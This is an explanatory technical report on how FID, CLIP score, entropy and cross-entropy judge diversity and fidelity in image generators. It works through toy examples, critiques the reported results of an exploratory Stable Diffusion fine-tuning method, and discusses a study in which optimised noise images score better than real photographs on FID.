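# Measuring diversity and fidelity in image generators: what FID, CLIP score, entropy and cross-entropy miss about rare images

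## Fidelity, diversity and the four scores

An image generator produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. Its developers want each picture to look as if it could belong to the collection, which is called fidelity, and the pictures as a set to show much of the collection's variety, which is called diversity. A generator can have either without the other. If it makes the same flawless portrait a thousand times, it has perfect fidelity but no diversity, and if it makes random coloured dots, its images vary but have no fidelity. Checking thousands of images by eye is slow, so researchers rely on automatic scores. The four that matter most for judging whether a generator produces rarer kinds of image are Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), CLIP score, entropy and cross-entropy.

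Many current generators are diffusion models. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, describes how they are trained. The training program adds random noise to an image in small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the process step by step. To make a new picture, the program starts from new random noise and applies the network repeatedly. Different starting noise gives a different picture. Text-to-image models also take a written description, the prompt, which steers the result.

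Because the starting noise is random, the output is random too, and some kinds of picture come out more often than others. A trained generator therefore defines a probability distribution over images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes training as bringing this distribution as close as possible to the unknown distribution behind the data. Below, q is the generator's distribution and p is the distribution to compare it with. Usually p is the distribution of real images, but it can also be that of the base model, the pre-trained generator before any fine-tuning or steering. The images that represent p form the reference set.

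An image's probability density measures how much probability a distribution puts near that image, which is more useful than the probability of the exact grid of pixels, since no exact grid has much chance of appearing twice. Suppose nine in ten photographs in a collection of bird pictures show a perched bird and one in ten shows a bird in flight. Perched birds lie in a high-density region, while birds in flight lie in a low-density, or rare, region because there are few of them, though the pictures are perfectly good. A smear halfway between the two poses, with one wing folded into a branch, is off-support, meaning that it lies outside the support of the data, the set of images the distribution can produce.

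That boundary is less sharp in a real model than in theory. A diffusion model that starts from ordinary Gaussian noise gives some probability density to almost any grid of pixels. De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) need a definite set of valid images for their theory in *Provable Maximum Entropy Manifold Exploration via Diffusion Models*, so they cut off the tails of the noise distribution to keep the model's support bounded. They treat that support as an approximation to the set of real images.

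### Copying the data and spreading over it

The word "diversity" is used for two different aims. The first is to match the data's proportions, so that if a tenth of the photographed birds are flying, a tenth of the generated birds are too. Ordinary training has this aim. The failure researchers most often fear here is mode collapse, the loss of whole kinds of image. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a generator putting large amounts of probability on a few small regions, where the images still make sense but lack the variety of the real data.

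The other aim is to spread more evenly over everything valid, so that perhaps half the birds fly. De Santi and colleagues want this for scientific discovery, where they argue that approximating the data distribution is not enough. A chemist who uses a generator to propose molecules, for example, gains little from more of the common ones. A generator that achieves this aim must depart from the data's proportions, so it cannot also copy them faithfully. It will do worse on scores that reward closeness to the data, while a faithful copy will do worse on scores that reward spread. One therefore has to know which aim a generator was meant to serve before interpreting its scores.

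### Scores that compare features

Comparing images pixel by pixel tells us little, since a photograph shifted slightly to the left looks the same but differs in nearly every pixel. Most metrics therefore first use a pre-trained network to turn each image into a list of numbers, or vector. These vectors lie in a feature space, where images with similar content should be close together. The oldest common choice of network is Inception-v3, which was trained to classify objects in photographs. Its last pooling layer, which Heusel and colleagues chose, gives 2,048 numbers per image.

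Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, is their invention. It reduces each set of images to two summaries in this space. The mean is the average feature vector. The covariance is a square table that records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together. The score is then

FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½)

where m and C are the mean and covariance of the generated images' features, and m_w and C_w those of the reference images. The first term squares the difference between the two means in every feature and adds up the results. In the second, Tr (the trace) adds up the diagonal of a table, and the power ½ stands for a matrix square root, the table that gives the original when multiplied by itself. That term is zero when the two covariances agree and grows as they differ.

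With a single feature the formula becomes much friendlier. Writing σ for the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, gives it as

(m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

or the squared gap between the means plus the squared gap between the spreads. The idea underneath is one of transport. Treat each distribution as a heap of sand and ask for the smallest average squared distance over which one must move the grains to turn one heap into the other. If both heaps are normal curves, the formula gives exactly that cost. For other shapes it gives only a lower bound.

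Two distributions are the same only if they agree on the averages of every function in a rich enough family. Heusel and colleagues acknowledged that, for practical reasons, they checked only the averages that give the mean and covariance. So FID, as *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026) puts it, compares Gaussian approximations of image features extracted by a neural network, rather than the distributions of the images themselves.

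FID compares a set of generated images with a reference set, without using prompts or probabilities. Heusel and colleagues compared 50,000 generated images with the whole training set. Lower scores are better, and a score of zero means that the image features of the two sets have the same mean and covariance. If the reference set comes from the base model, however, zero shows only that fine-tuning has left the mean and covariance unchanged, which is a poor result for a generator that was supposed to explore.

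FID remains standard. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (October 2026) reports it for two image collections but uses a different version of the Inception network for each, so the two sets of scores are not on the same scale. Some authors have dropped Inception altogether. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, define the same formula for any feature network and call it the Fréchet distance. Every version mixes fidelity with diversity in a single number. Hall, Mañas and colleagues (2024), in *EvalGIM*, a library of evaluation code from Meta, found that FID can obscure whether a model's strength is image quality or variety.

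CLIP score answers a separate question, whether a picture matches its text. CLIP is a network that learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web to place an image and its caption close together in one shared feature space. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, built a score on it for judging captions that a program had written for a given picture. Makers of text-to-image models turned the use round and judge the picture against the prompt. For a text vector c and an image vector v the score is

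CLIP-S(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The maximum replaces negative values with zero, although Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine. Their cosines ranged from about 0 to about 0.4, and the factor 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. Some software multiplies the cosine by 100 instead, so a cosine of 0.3 may be reported as 0.75 or 30.

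The CLIP score for a set of images is the average score of its image-text pairs. It requires only the generated images and their prompts, not reference images, and a higher score means a closer match. The average doesn't compare generated images with one another, so a thousand copies of one well-matched image get the same score as that image alone.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

The remaining scores work on probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

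H(q) = −Σ q(x) log q(x)

The sum runs over every possible outcome x, and q(x) is the probability of that outcome. The quantity −log q(x), often called the surprise of x, is larger for less likely outcomes, and entropy is the average surprise over draws from q. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. It is 0 when one outcome is certain. A fair die has entropy ln 6, about 1.79 nats, and *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) points out that loading the die lowers its entropy because the roll becomes easier to predict.

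Images vary continuously, so an integral replaces the sum and q(x) becomes a probability density. A density can exceed 1, so entropy can be negative, and its value depends on the units of x. For example, a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.3 has an entropy of 0.215 nats, while one with standard deviation 0.1 has an entropy of −0.884 nats. Entropy is therefore useful mainly for comparing distributions on the same scale.

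Computing entropy requires the generator's own probability density but no reference. Higher entropy means the generator's outputs are more spread out, which is good for exploration up to a point. Among images with a fixed range of pixel values, pure random noise has the highest entropy. De Santi and colleagues, who use entropy to measure exploration, therefore maximise it only over distributions that stay within the base model's support.

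Cross-entropy brings in the second distribution. Draw images from q and measure their surprise under p:

H(q, p) = −Σ q(x) log p(x)

*From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025) explains cross-entropy as the average length of a message that reports outcomes from one distribution in a code designed for the other. It is high when the generator often makes images that have low probability under p. Nobody can sum over all possible images, so in practice one uses a Monte Carlo estimate, which means generating N images, calculating log p for each, averaging the results and changing the sign. Evaluating p is the hard part, because many models can generate images but can't calculate how probable an image is.

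Cross-entropy depends on the order of the two distributions. Training minimizes it with samples from the data and probabilities from the model. Here the samples come from the generator and the probabilities from the data, and neither a higher nor a lower value is always better. Authors who want exploration treat a high value as progress. For copying the data, the right value is the entropy of the data, and a generator can score above or below it.

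The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far q departs from p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the sum splits into H(q, p) minus H(q). Rearranged, this gives

H(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

an identity that *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) lists among the basic properties of cross-entropy. It shows why a rise in cross-entropy is hard to interpret. The generator may have spread out, or it may have moved away from p without spreading at all, and the sum looks the same.

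Lower KL divergence is better, and the measure is not symmetric. KL(q‖p) is infinite if q puts probability somewhere p has none, while KL(p‖q) is infinite if q misses something that p contains. This second property is why Lai and colleagues say that training on KL(p‖q), where p is the data distribution, encourages a model to cover every kind of image.

### Five toy generators

An example with one feature and two kinds of image is small enough to work out by hand. Real images have a feature value of 0 (a perched bird) with probability 90% and 1 (a bird in flight) with probability 10%. Any other value is an image of nothing recognizable. There are five generators. Generator A matches the real distribution exactly. B produces 0 and 1 equally often, C produces only 0, and D produces only 1. E samples from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.3. The example and its calculations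 are original to this report.

The data have mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.3. B has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so its squared Fréchet distance to the data is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20. C has mean 0 and standard deviation 0, so its squared distance is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. Each generator's cross-entropy is the average surprise of the points it generates, where a point at 0 has a surprise of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and a point at 1 has a surprise of −ln 0.1 = 2.303.

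| Generator | Output | Squared Fréchet distance | Entropy H(q), nats | Cross-entropy H(q, p), nats | KL(q‖p), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (90%), 1 (10%) | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| B | 0 (50%), 1 (50%) | 0.20 | 0.693 | 1.204 | 0.511 |
| C | always 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| D | always 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| E | normal curve, mean 0.1, standard deviation 0.3 | 0 | 0.215, on the continuous scale | infinite | infinite |

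CLIP score has no column because it depends on a prompt. If the prompt is "a bird" and both poses fit it equally well, A, B, C and D all get the same score.

In the Fréchet column, C scores better than B, with half the distance, although C has lost the rare kind completely and B makes both kinds and nothing else. This can also happen when B is less extreme. If a generator makes the rare point with probability r, its squared distance is 0.1 + 0.8r − 0.6√(r(1 − r)). This is zero at the true rate, r = 0.1, and rises to 0.10 at r = 0.36. A generator that shows birds in flight 36% of the time therefore gets the same distance as one that never shows them, and a generator that shows them more often than that gets a larger distance.

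The ranking is the same without the Gaussian approximation. The full transport cost, computed on the actual points, is 0.40 for B and 0.10 for C, because B moves 40% of the probability from one point to the other and C moves 10%. C is closer to the data in that sense, so the ranking is defensible if the aim is to copy the data, but it is misleading as a measure of diversity.

The shortcut fails on generator E. Its mean and standard deviation equal those of the data, so its distance is 0, the same perfect score as A's. Yet about three quarters of its output lies more than 0.1 from both valid points, and only about 0.3% falls within 0.1 of point 1, the rare kind, compared with 10% of the data. The full transport cost is 0.075, which is small but not zero. No one would train a generator to match only two summary numbers, but *What FID Hides* (2026) demonstrates the same failure with features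 of real photographs.

Cross-entropy clearly separates E from the other generators because its value for E is infinite. The data distribution gives zero probability to everything except 0 and 1, and a draw from a normal curve practically never lands exactly on either. Among the other four, D has the highest value, even though it has collapsed onto the rare point. For these four, cross-entropy is 0.105 + 2.197r, where r is the share of rare images, so it keeps rising past B, the most even generator, until r = 1. Fine-tuning a generator to maximise cross-entropy alone, while staying within the support, would therefore produce D.

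C has a lower cross-entropy than A, the perfect copy. Its KL(q‖p) is only 0.105 nats, even though it has lost a whole kind of image, and would be smaller still if that kind were rarer. When developers fine-tune a generator towards some reward, such as a rating for how well pictures follow their prompts, they often subtract a penalty based on KL(q‖p), with the base model as p, to keep the generator from drifting away from the base model. Passaro and colleagues report that aggressive fine-tuning still often leads to mode collapse. They attribute this to how developers implement the penalty, which acts on the steps of the sampling process and only indirectly on the finished images. The toy example suggests a further reason, that even an exact penalty of this kind is small when the generator drops something rare. Reversing the order gives a very different result, with KL(p‖q) at 0.368 for B and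 infinite for C.

Entropy distinguishes B from D, which cross-entropy alone cannot reliably do. B has a high cross-entropy of 1.204 and an entropy of 0.693 nats, the maximum for two outcomes, whereas D has an even higher cross-entropy and zero entropy. Entropy alone is not enough either, because it is 0 for both C and D and would be as high as B's for a generator that split its output evenly between two kinds of nonsense. Both numbers are quick to compute for two points, but for a model of photographs, entropy requires estimating the generator's own probability density, which is difficult and error-prone.

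## An image model fine-tuned to explore, and the numbers used to judge it

De Santi and colleagues ran into this problem when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to make pictures it rarely produces. They could not compute the entropy of such a large model, so they reported FID, CLIP score and a form of cross-entropy, with the base model as the reference. Their training objective has a one-line exact solution, so we can work out how the scores should change if the method works and compare that with the published numbers.

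### A reward for surprise

Here the reward that fine-tuning tries to raise is each image's surprise under the base model, −log p(x). The fine-tuned distribution q should maximise

E_q[−log p(x)] − α KL(q‖p)

where E_q stands for the average over images drawn from q. The first term is the cross-entropy H(q, p). The second is the usual KL penalty, and the user chooses its weight α.

De Santi and colleagues aim for high entropy but maximise cross-entropy because fine-tuning methods need a reward that stays fixed for each image, whereas an image's surprise under q changes as soon as q does. They therefore use −log p(x) as an approximation. Up to a constant, it is the rate at which entropy grows when the base model gives a little more probability to x. Like a tangent to a curve, the approximation is accurate near the base model and misleading far from it, and the KL penalty keeps q close.

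Writing out both terms and collecting everything that contains q gives

H(q, p) − α KL(q‖p) = α log Z − α KL(q‖q*), with q*(x) = p(x)^(1−1/α) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes q* sum to 1. Only the last term depends on q, and it is a penalty that is zero when q equals q*, so q* is the best possible q. Passaro and colleagues show that, for any reward r and penalty weight β, the general rule is to multiply the base density by exp(r/β) and rescale. Setting r = −log p and β = α gives the same power of p.

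The ideal fine-tuned model is thus the base model with every density raised to the power 1 − 1/α. In the bird example, the base model shows a perched bird 90% of the time and a bird in flight 10% of the time.

| α | Power of p | Perched | In flight | Entropy, nats | Cross-entropy to base, nats | Squared Fréchet distance to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
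| 2 | 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0.562 | 0.655 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 1.204 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 10% | 90% | 0.325 | 2.083 | 0.64 |

As the penalty weakens, entropy rises to its maximum at α = 1 and then falls back to where it started, because the model has replaced one lopsided distribution with another. Cross-entropy and Fréchet distance keep rising throughout. The entropy and cross-entropy patterns do not depend on the bird example. As the power, s, falls, the cross-entropy of the ideal solution grows at a rate equal to the variance of log p over the generated images, which is never negative. Entropy grows at s times that rate, so it rises while s is positive and falls once s is negative.

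The penalty also does not exclude the base model's mistakes. De Santi and colleagues point out that for any α above zero the solution stays inside the base model's support, since KL(q‖p) would otherwise be infinite, but a trained model's support includes its mistakes. A rare good image and a rare bad one get the same reward if they are equally unlikely under the base model. Suppose the base model shows a perched bird 89.9% of the time, a flying bird 10% of the time and a smear 0.1% of the time. At α = 2 the ideal solution has 2.4% smears. At α = 1 all three outcomes are equally likely, so a third of the pictures are smears, and at α = 0.5 the share is 98.9%. De Santi and colleagues recommend a high α for staying close to what is valid under the base model, and a low α mainly where a separate checker can reject bad results, as chemists have for molecules.

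### From one step to repeated rounds

De Santi and colleagues can use −log p as a reward without computing the base model's density p, which is difficult, because their fine-tuning method needs only the reward's gradient, the direction in which the reward increases. The gradient of log p(x) points from an image towards more probable images nearby. Statisticians call this gradient the score (unrelated to scores such as FID), and a diffusion network learns to estimate it in order to remove noise. The reward's gradient is the same vector with its sign reversed, so the base model already supplies it.

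For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the score is −(x − m)/σ², which points towards the mean and grows in size with distance from it. Reversing the score pushes samples outwards, while the KL penalty pulls them back. At α = 2 the two balance at a normal distribution with twice the original variance. At α = 1 the exponent on p is zero, so the ideal solution is uniform. The theory needs a bounded support because no uniform distribution exists on an infinite line.

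The fine-tuning uses an existing method called Adjoint Matching. It generates pictures and keeps the intermediate steps, computes the reward's gradient at the finished picture, carries that gradient backwards through the steps, and trains the network to adjust each step accordingly. *Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data* (2026), a sequel from the same group, notes that the formula for the score diverges at the last step, as the noise runs out, which makes training unstable. It uses the scores from the whole sampling process instead.

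De Santi and colleagues prove that one round at α = 1 reaches the highest entropy possible on the support if the score is exact and the solver finds the true optimum. Neither condition holds for a real network, so they repeat the procedure. Their algorithm, S-MEME (Score-based Maximum Entropy Manifold Exploration), uses the output of each round as the base model for the next. With α = 2 and perfect optimisation, the share of flying birds would rise from 10% to 25%, then 37%, then 43%, approaching an even split. With α = 0.5 it would jump to 90%, fall back to 10% and return to 90%, so too weak a penalty can prevent the rounds from converging.

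They also prove that the repeated version converges to the maximum-entropy distribution if the solver's errors shrink quickly enough and the step sizes, 1/α for each round, follow a standard decreasing schedule. The guaranteed convergence is very slow, with a bound that shrinks roughly like 1/log log k after k rounds (log log of a million is about 2.6). The bound therefore offers no assurance about the three rounds used in the image experiment. The penalty in each round also ties the new model only to the previous one, so nothing in the objective keeps the third model close to the original.

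### What the two experiments measured

De Santi and colleagues first tested the method in two dimensions, where one can plot every sample. They trained a small diffusion model on 10,000 points drawn from a compact, crowded region and a wide, sparse one, and the model put most of its samples in the crowded region. They then split the same 6,000 training steps into one, two, three or four rounds, so that any difference would come from the repetition and not from extra training. They could estimate entropy directly by tracking how the density changes along the sampling process. After four rounds, entropy was well above the base model's. A plot of 80,000 samples showed a much more even spread, with more points in the sparse region, and the samples still kept to the shape of the data. This is direct evidence that the method can do what the theory predicts, at least in this two-dimensional case.

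The second experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "A creative architecture." and a guidance setting of 8, which is standard for that model. Guidance pushes each image towards its prompt. Training was light and ran on a single graphics processor. Each of the three rounds generated 80 images to learn from and took 200 gradient steps. The evaluation compared 3,000 images from each model with the base model's images.

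| | Base model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID to the base model | 0.0 | 10.25 | 9.83 | 19.15 |
| CLIP score | 22.27 | 20.79 | 20.88 | 19.86 |
| Cross-entropy to the base model, nats | −1916.47 | 564.72 | 482.81 | 843.88 |

They use proxies because computing log p(x) for images from a large diffusion model is intractable, and evaluating the entropy of the fine-tuned models would take too much computation. FID and cross-entropy are proxies for how far the distribution has moved, and CLIP score is a proxy for whether the images still match the prompt. They interpret the table as showing that the model moves away from its starting point while keeping a high CLIP score. They also compare images generated from the same starting noise before and after fine-tuning, and see more complex and original buildings in the later ones, which they think likely come from lower-density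 regions. For three other prompts (impressionist paintings, furniture and cars), they show images but report no scores.

A separate, smaller run measured diversity with the Vendi score, which can be read as an effective number of distinct images. On 300 images, the score was 1.53 for the base model, 1.70 ± 0.08 after one round and 1.63 ± 0.07 after two, while the CLIP score stayed at 0.22 (22 on the main table's scale). De Santi and colleagues retrained the models for this run with a higher learning rate and fewer steps, and the three models in the main table have no Vendi score. The gain is small for a measure that could in principle reach 300, though the researchers acknowledge that the value depends on the choice of feature space and similarity formula. This is the only run on images that compares the generated pictures with each other.

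### Exploration or damage

A rising FID is consistent with exploration, since the toy table also shows that distance from the base model should grow as the rare kind becomes more common. But the distance would also grow if the buildings became garbled, or if the model collapsed onto a few unusual ones, like generator D. FID can't separate these cases because it measures only the size of the change in the features. Passaro and colleagues treat FID to the pre-trained model as unwanted drift. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks, placing the right objects in a picture and rendering text, and compared their method with others that had reached the same reward. Theirs reduced drift by up to 12% and raised diversity by up to 29%, as measured by DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of which pictures look alike. The competing methods had lost variety as they moved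 away from the base model. A larger distance from the base model may therefore go with more diversity or with less, depending on what the fine-tuning did.

De Santi and colleagues describe FID and cross-entropy as increasing with the number of rounds, but both are lower after round 2 than after round 1. In the ideal solution, cross-entropy to the original model rises with every round as long as α is above 1. α seems to have been above 1 here, since they scaled the reward by 0.1, which gives α = 10 if the solver keeps its usual penalty weight of 1. The drop in cross-entropy could therefore come from imperfect optimisation, chance variation in the sample of 3,000 images, or a gap between the proxy and the true cross-entropy. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds would help to tell these apart, but the main table has one run per round and no error bars. In the Vendi run, which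 used three seeds, round 2 is also no better than round 1.

The CLIP score fell from 22.27 to 19.86, or 11%, which De Santi and colleagues describe as preserved. Whether that is fair depends on how pictures unrelated to architecture would score, and the table doesn't include that comparison. A drop of 2.4 points is small if unrelated pictures score 5 but serious if they score 15. An unusual building might also score lower because CLIP's training data contains few similar pictures with that caption, in which case successful exploration would lower the score. The prompt also makes the test easier to pass, because many pictures would count as creative architecture.

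None of the numbers involves real photographs, so only the printed samples offer any check on whether the images resemble real ones. In the table, FID and cross-entropy rise and CLIP score drops a little for the third model, as they would if it had started to produce buildings that look slightly melted.

### How much cross-entropy an unchanged model would show

Most of the increase in cross-entropy from −1916 to 565 would probably appear even if fine-tuning had done nothing, although the increase looks like the strongest evidence in the table.

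De Santi and colleagues did not compute the cross-entropy defined earlier, which needs log p. They passed the images through Inception-v3, fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the features of each set, as FID does, and computed the cross-entropy between the two normal distributions. For generated images with mean m_q and covariance C_q, and a base model with mean m_p and covariance C_p, that is

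H = ½ [ d ln 2π + ln det C_p + Tr(C_p⁻¹ C_q) + (m_q − m_p)ᵀ C_p⁻¹ (m_q − m_p) ]

where d is the number of features, 2,048, and det is the determinant, which here measures the volume that the base model's features occupy. The first two terms depend only on the base model. The third compares the spread of the generated images with that of the base images, and the fourth is the squared distance between the means in units of the base model's spread. The result can be negative, as entropy can, because the features have small variances.

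The base model's FID is exactly 0.0. FID is biased upward on finite samples, so two separate samples of 3,000 images from one model would give a value above zero. The same 3,000 images were therefore almost certainly used on both sides of the comparison. In that case, the fourth term of the cross-entropy formula is zero, and the third is the trace of a matrix times its own inverse, which is exactly 2,048. The fine-tuned models lack this advantage because their new images are evaluated with a covariance estimated from the base model's images.

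That matters because the formula uses the inverse of the covariance, and the inverse of an estimated covariance is too large on average. Astronomers who fit models to noisy measurements know the problem well. Hartlap, Simon and Schneider (2006), in *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic*, set out the size of the error for independent, normally distributed data. With n samples and d features, and the mean estimated from the same data, the inverse is inflated by a factor of

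(n − 1) / (n − d − 2)

They confirmed it with simulations. With one feature and five samples, the factor is already 2. When d exceeds n − 1, the estimated covariance cannot be inverted. The correction is now routine in the field, and *Denoising clustering covariance matrices with Rotational Invariant Estimators* (2026) calls it the Hartlap factor.

This happens because 3,000 images are too few to estimate the variance accurately in all 2,048 directions of feature space. In some directions, the sampled images happen to vary much less than the model's output does. Inverting the covariance turns those small variances into large numbers, so the formula treats a new image from the same model as an extreme outlier even when it varies by a normal amount in those directions.

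For n = 3,000 and d = 2,048 the factor is 2,999/950, or about 3.16, so the third term for a new sample from the unchanged base model would average about 6,465 instead of 2,048. Half the difference is about 2,209 nats, and the fourth term adds another 2 for the chance difference between the two means. Adding both to the −1916 listed in the table for the first sample gives a same-model baseline of roughly +290, the score a second sample from unchanged Stable Diffusion would get.

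This estimate is original to this text and rests on three assumptions. The first is that the base model's entry scores a sample against itself, as the FID of 0.0 suggests. The second is that the Inception features follow a normal distribution, which can only be approximately true because they are averages of activations that are never negative. The third is that the code inverted the plain covariance, without the small correction that programmers sometimes add for stability. The factor is also sensitive to the exact number of images at this sample size. With 2,900 images it would be 3.41 and would add about 2,470 nats, which would put the baseline near +550. The figure of +290 is therefore a rough guide, but any plausible version of it accounts for most of the 2,481-nat jump between the base model and round 1.

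If the estimate is right, the remaining differences are modest. The three rounds exceed the baseline by about 270, 190 and 550 nats, but the same oversized inverse inflates these differences too. Dividing by 3.16 leaves about 86, 60 and 174 nats, with the rounds in the same order. Even the largest averages less than a tenth of a nat per feature over 2,048 features. Fine-tuning probably did change the distribution, most clearly in round 3. Scoring a second sample of 3,000 images from the base model in the same way would have settled the matter directly. With 50,000 images per model, the inflation would add only about 44 nats.

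### Later work on exploratory fine-tuning

*Flow Density Control* (De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's next method, which penalizes distance from the original model in every round. For exploration, the objective is now the entropy of q minus α KL(q‖p), and the same algebra as before gives an ideal solution proportional to p^(α/(1+α)). That power lies between 0 and 1 for every positive α, so the ideal model can flatten the distribution but can't make rarer images more likely than common ones. With α = 0.5 the birds in flight would make up about 32% of the output, and as α approaches 0 their share approaches 50%. In the paper's two-dimensional experiment, estimated entropy rose as predicted, from 7.00 at α = 0.5 to 7.14 at α = 0.

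For images, they again fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on one prompt, "A creative bridge design.", for two rounds. This time they reported neither FID nor cross-entropy. They computed the Vendi score on 100 images, using CLIP features, and both it and the CLIP score were higher than the base model's. These two measurements suit the purpose better, since the Vendi score measures variety within the set and the CLIP score measures how well the images match the prompt. But α was 0.001, so the penalty for distance from the original model had little effect, and they still did not check whether the bridges look real.

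The sequel that added scores from the whole sampling process also tested whether S-MEME's samples were valid, which the first paper did not. Its new method, Flow Expander, uses a verifier, a function that returns 1 for a valid result and 0 for an invalid one, and trains the model to raise entropy only within the verifier's limits. In a two-dimensional example with a known valid region, S-MEME reached an entropy of 2.17 with 73% of its samples valid, while Flow Expander reached 1.97 with 99% valid. A third method, which enforced validity without seeking variety, also had 99% valid samples but an entropy of only 0.72. Entropy alone would rank S-MEME first despite its invalid samples.

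The sequel found the same trade-off on molecules. Flow Density Control raised the Vendi score of a generator of drug-like molecules from 476 to 508, while the share of valid molecules fell from 72% to 66%. Flow Expander reached a score of 529 with 82% valid. Its advantage in validity is partly built in, because the final test includes the filter used in training, which rejects molecules whose atoms are closer than 0.975 ångströms. The rest of the test is an independent check by RDKit, a chemistry program. No comparable program exists for photographs of buildings, so a fine-tuned image model is harder to assess than a molecule generator. For verifiers that catch only some errors, the sequel keeps the penalty on KL divergence from the base model as a second safeguard, and recommends a heavier penalty the less the verifier can detect.

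*Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models* (Janmohamed, Correia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to explore without retraining the model. A program searches for starting noise and prompt vectors that produce pictures unlike those it has already kept, and discards any picture whose CLIP score falls below a threshold. The paper measures FID against real images, not against the base model's output. With 36 prompts on SDXL-Turbo, the method scored 81.90, compared with 100.12 for ordinary sampling with random seeds. On the larger Flux model, it scored 137.58, compared with 180.03. The lower scores mean that exploration brought the output closer to real photographs, which makes sense if the base model covers less variety than the photographs do.

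Their comparisons also include a search variant that added random noise halfway through sampling. Inspection showed that its pictures on Flux were heavily corrupted, but its diversity and total CLIP scores did not differ significantly from the main method's. Diversity, the average distance between pictures in DreamSim's feature space, was 0.498 for the variant and 0.489 for the main method, and the total CLIP scores were 19.46 and 19.85. FID against real images was worse for the corrupted set, at 163.31 compared with 137.58. The Stable Diffusion table cannot rule out corruption of this kind. Another search method in the same study had a high diversity score partly because it produced pictures of dogs for a prompt asking for a glass of orange juice.

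Comparing a model's images with a real reference set therefore helps to detect damage, but successful exploration also worsens the score, as it did for generator B in the bird example.

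## Noise images that score better than photographs on FID

FID can miss damage even when the reference set is real photographs. *What FID Hides*, published by the statistician Hao Chen in August 2026, describes 512 noise images that got a better FID against ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, than other ImageNet photographs did.

Chen started with 64×64-pixel images of random noise and passed them through Inception-v3. A program repeatedly calculated how changing each pixel would bring the mean and covariance of the resulting features closer to those of a reference set of photographs, then adjusted the pixels while keeping the network fixed. The finished images still look like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 photographs not used in the process (lower is better). On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, the noise scored 31.1 and the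 photographs 76.0.

### Matching the mean and covariance

Matching the mean and covariance is enough for an FID of zero, as generator E showed. This is a problem because different distributions can have the same mean and covariance. Chen gives a short proof that there is always another distribution with the same two values.

Any distribution p that varies at all shares its mean and covariance with at least one other distribution. If p is not normal, the normal distribution with the same mean and covariance is one example. If p is normal, another can be built from the principal directions of its covariance matrix, along which the features vary without being correlated with each other. For each direction, a separate fair coin flip decides whether to move one standard deviation up or down from the mean. The ups and downs balance, so the mean stays the same. Every outcome lies exactly one standard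 deviation from the mean in each direction, so the variances stay the same, and the separate flips keep the directions uncorrelated. The new distribution has only a finite number of points, so it cannot be normal.

In the bird example, the first step gives generator E. The second gives a generator that produces −0.2 half the time and 0.4 the other half, which are one standard deviation below and above the mean. Its squared Fréchet distance to the data is also zero, even though it never produces a bird.

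The proof concerns features, so one still has to find images that produce the right ones. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, so Chen's program could adjust about 6.3 million numbers across the 512 images, three times the 2.1 million or so in the mean and covariance of 2,048 features. The match was still imperfect, since the FID was above zero. When Chen edited the features directly, the match was nearly exact. A two-cluster set of 2,500 feature vectors, adjusted to have the mean and covariance of real CIFAR-10 features, got an FID of 0.003, while a second set of real images got 19.5.

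These comparisons favour the fakes, because Chen fitted them to the same reference set used to score them. The mean and covariance of a few hundred photographs partly reflect which photographs happened to be sampled. The noise images matched these accidents of sampling, which gave them an advantage over held-out photographs. Chen also ran a fairer version, in which the two-cluster features had the mean and covariance of the whole population instead of one sample. With 2,000 images per set, the fakes scored 24.5 and real images 24.3. With 25,000, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99. The fakes therefore beat real photographs only when fitted to the reference set. Otherwise they tie, which is still a serious failure for a score that should tell the two apart.

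### Why the photographs scored so badly

Real photographs scored 58.6, despite coming from the same collection as the reference set, because the sample was small. Any two samples from one source differ by chance, and FID counts every difference as positive, so these differences add up instead of cancelling. For one normally distributed feature with standard deviation σ, the squared distance between two samples of n images from the same source averages about 3σ²/n. Inception has 2,048 features, which form about two million pairs, and chance correlations within those pairs cause nearly all of the bias.

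Chen's comparisons of real CIFAR-10 images with other real CIFAR-10 images show how quickly it shrinks.

| Images in each set | FID between two sets of real images |
|---|---|
| 200 | 121.0 |
| 2,000 | 24.3 |
| 2,500 | 19.5 |
| 25,000 | 1.99 |

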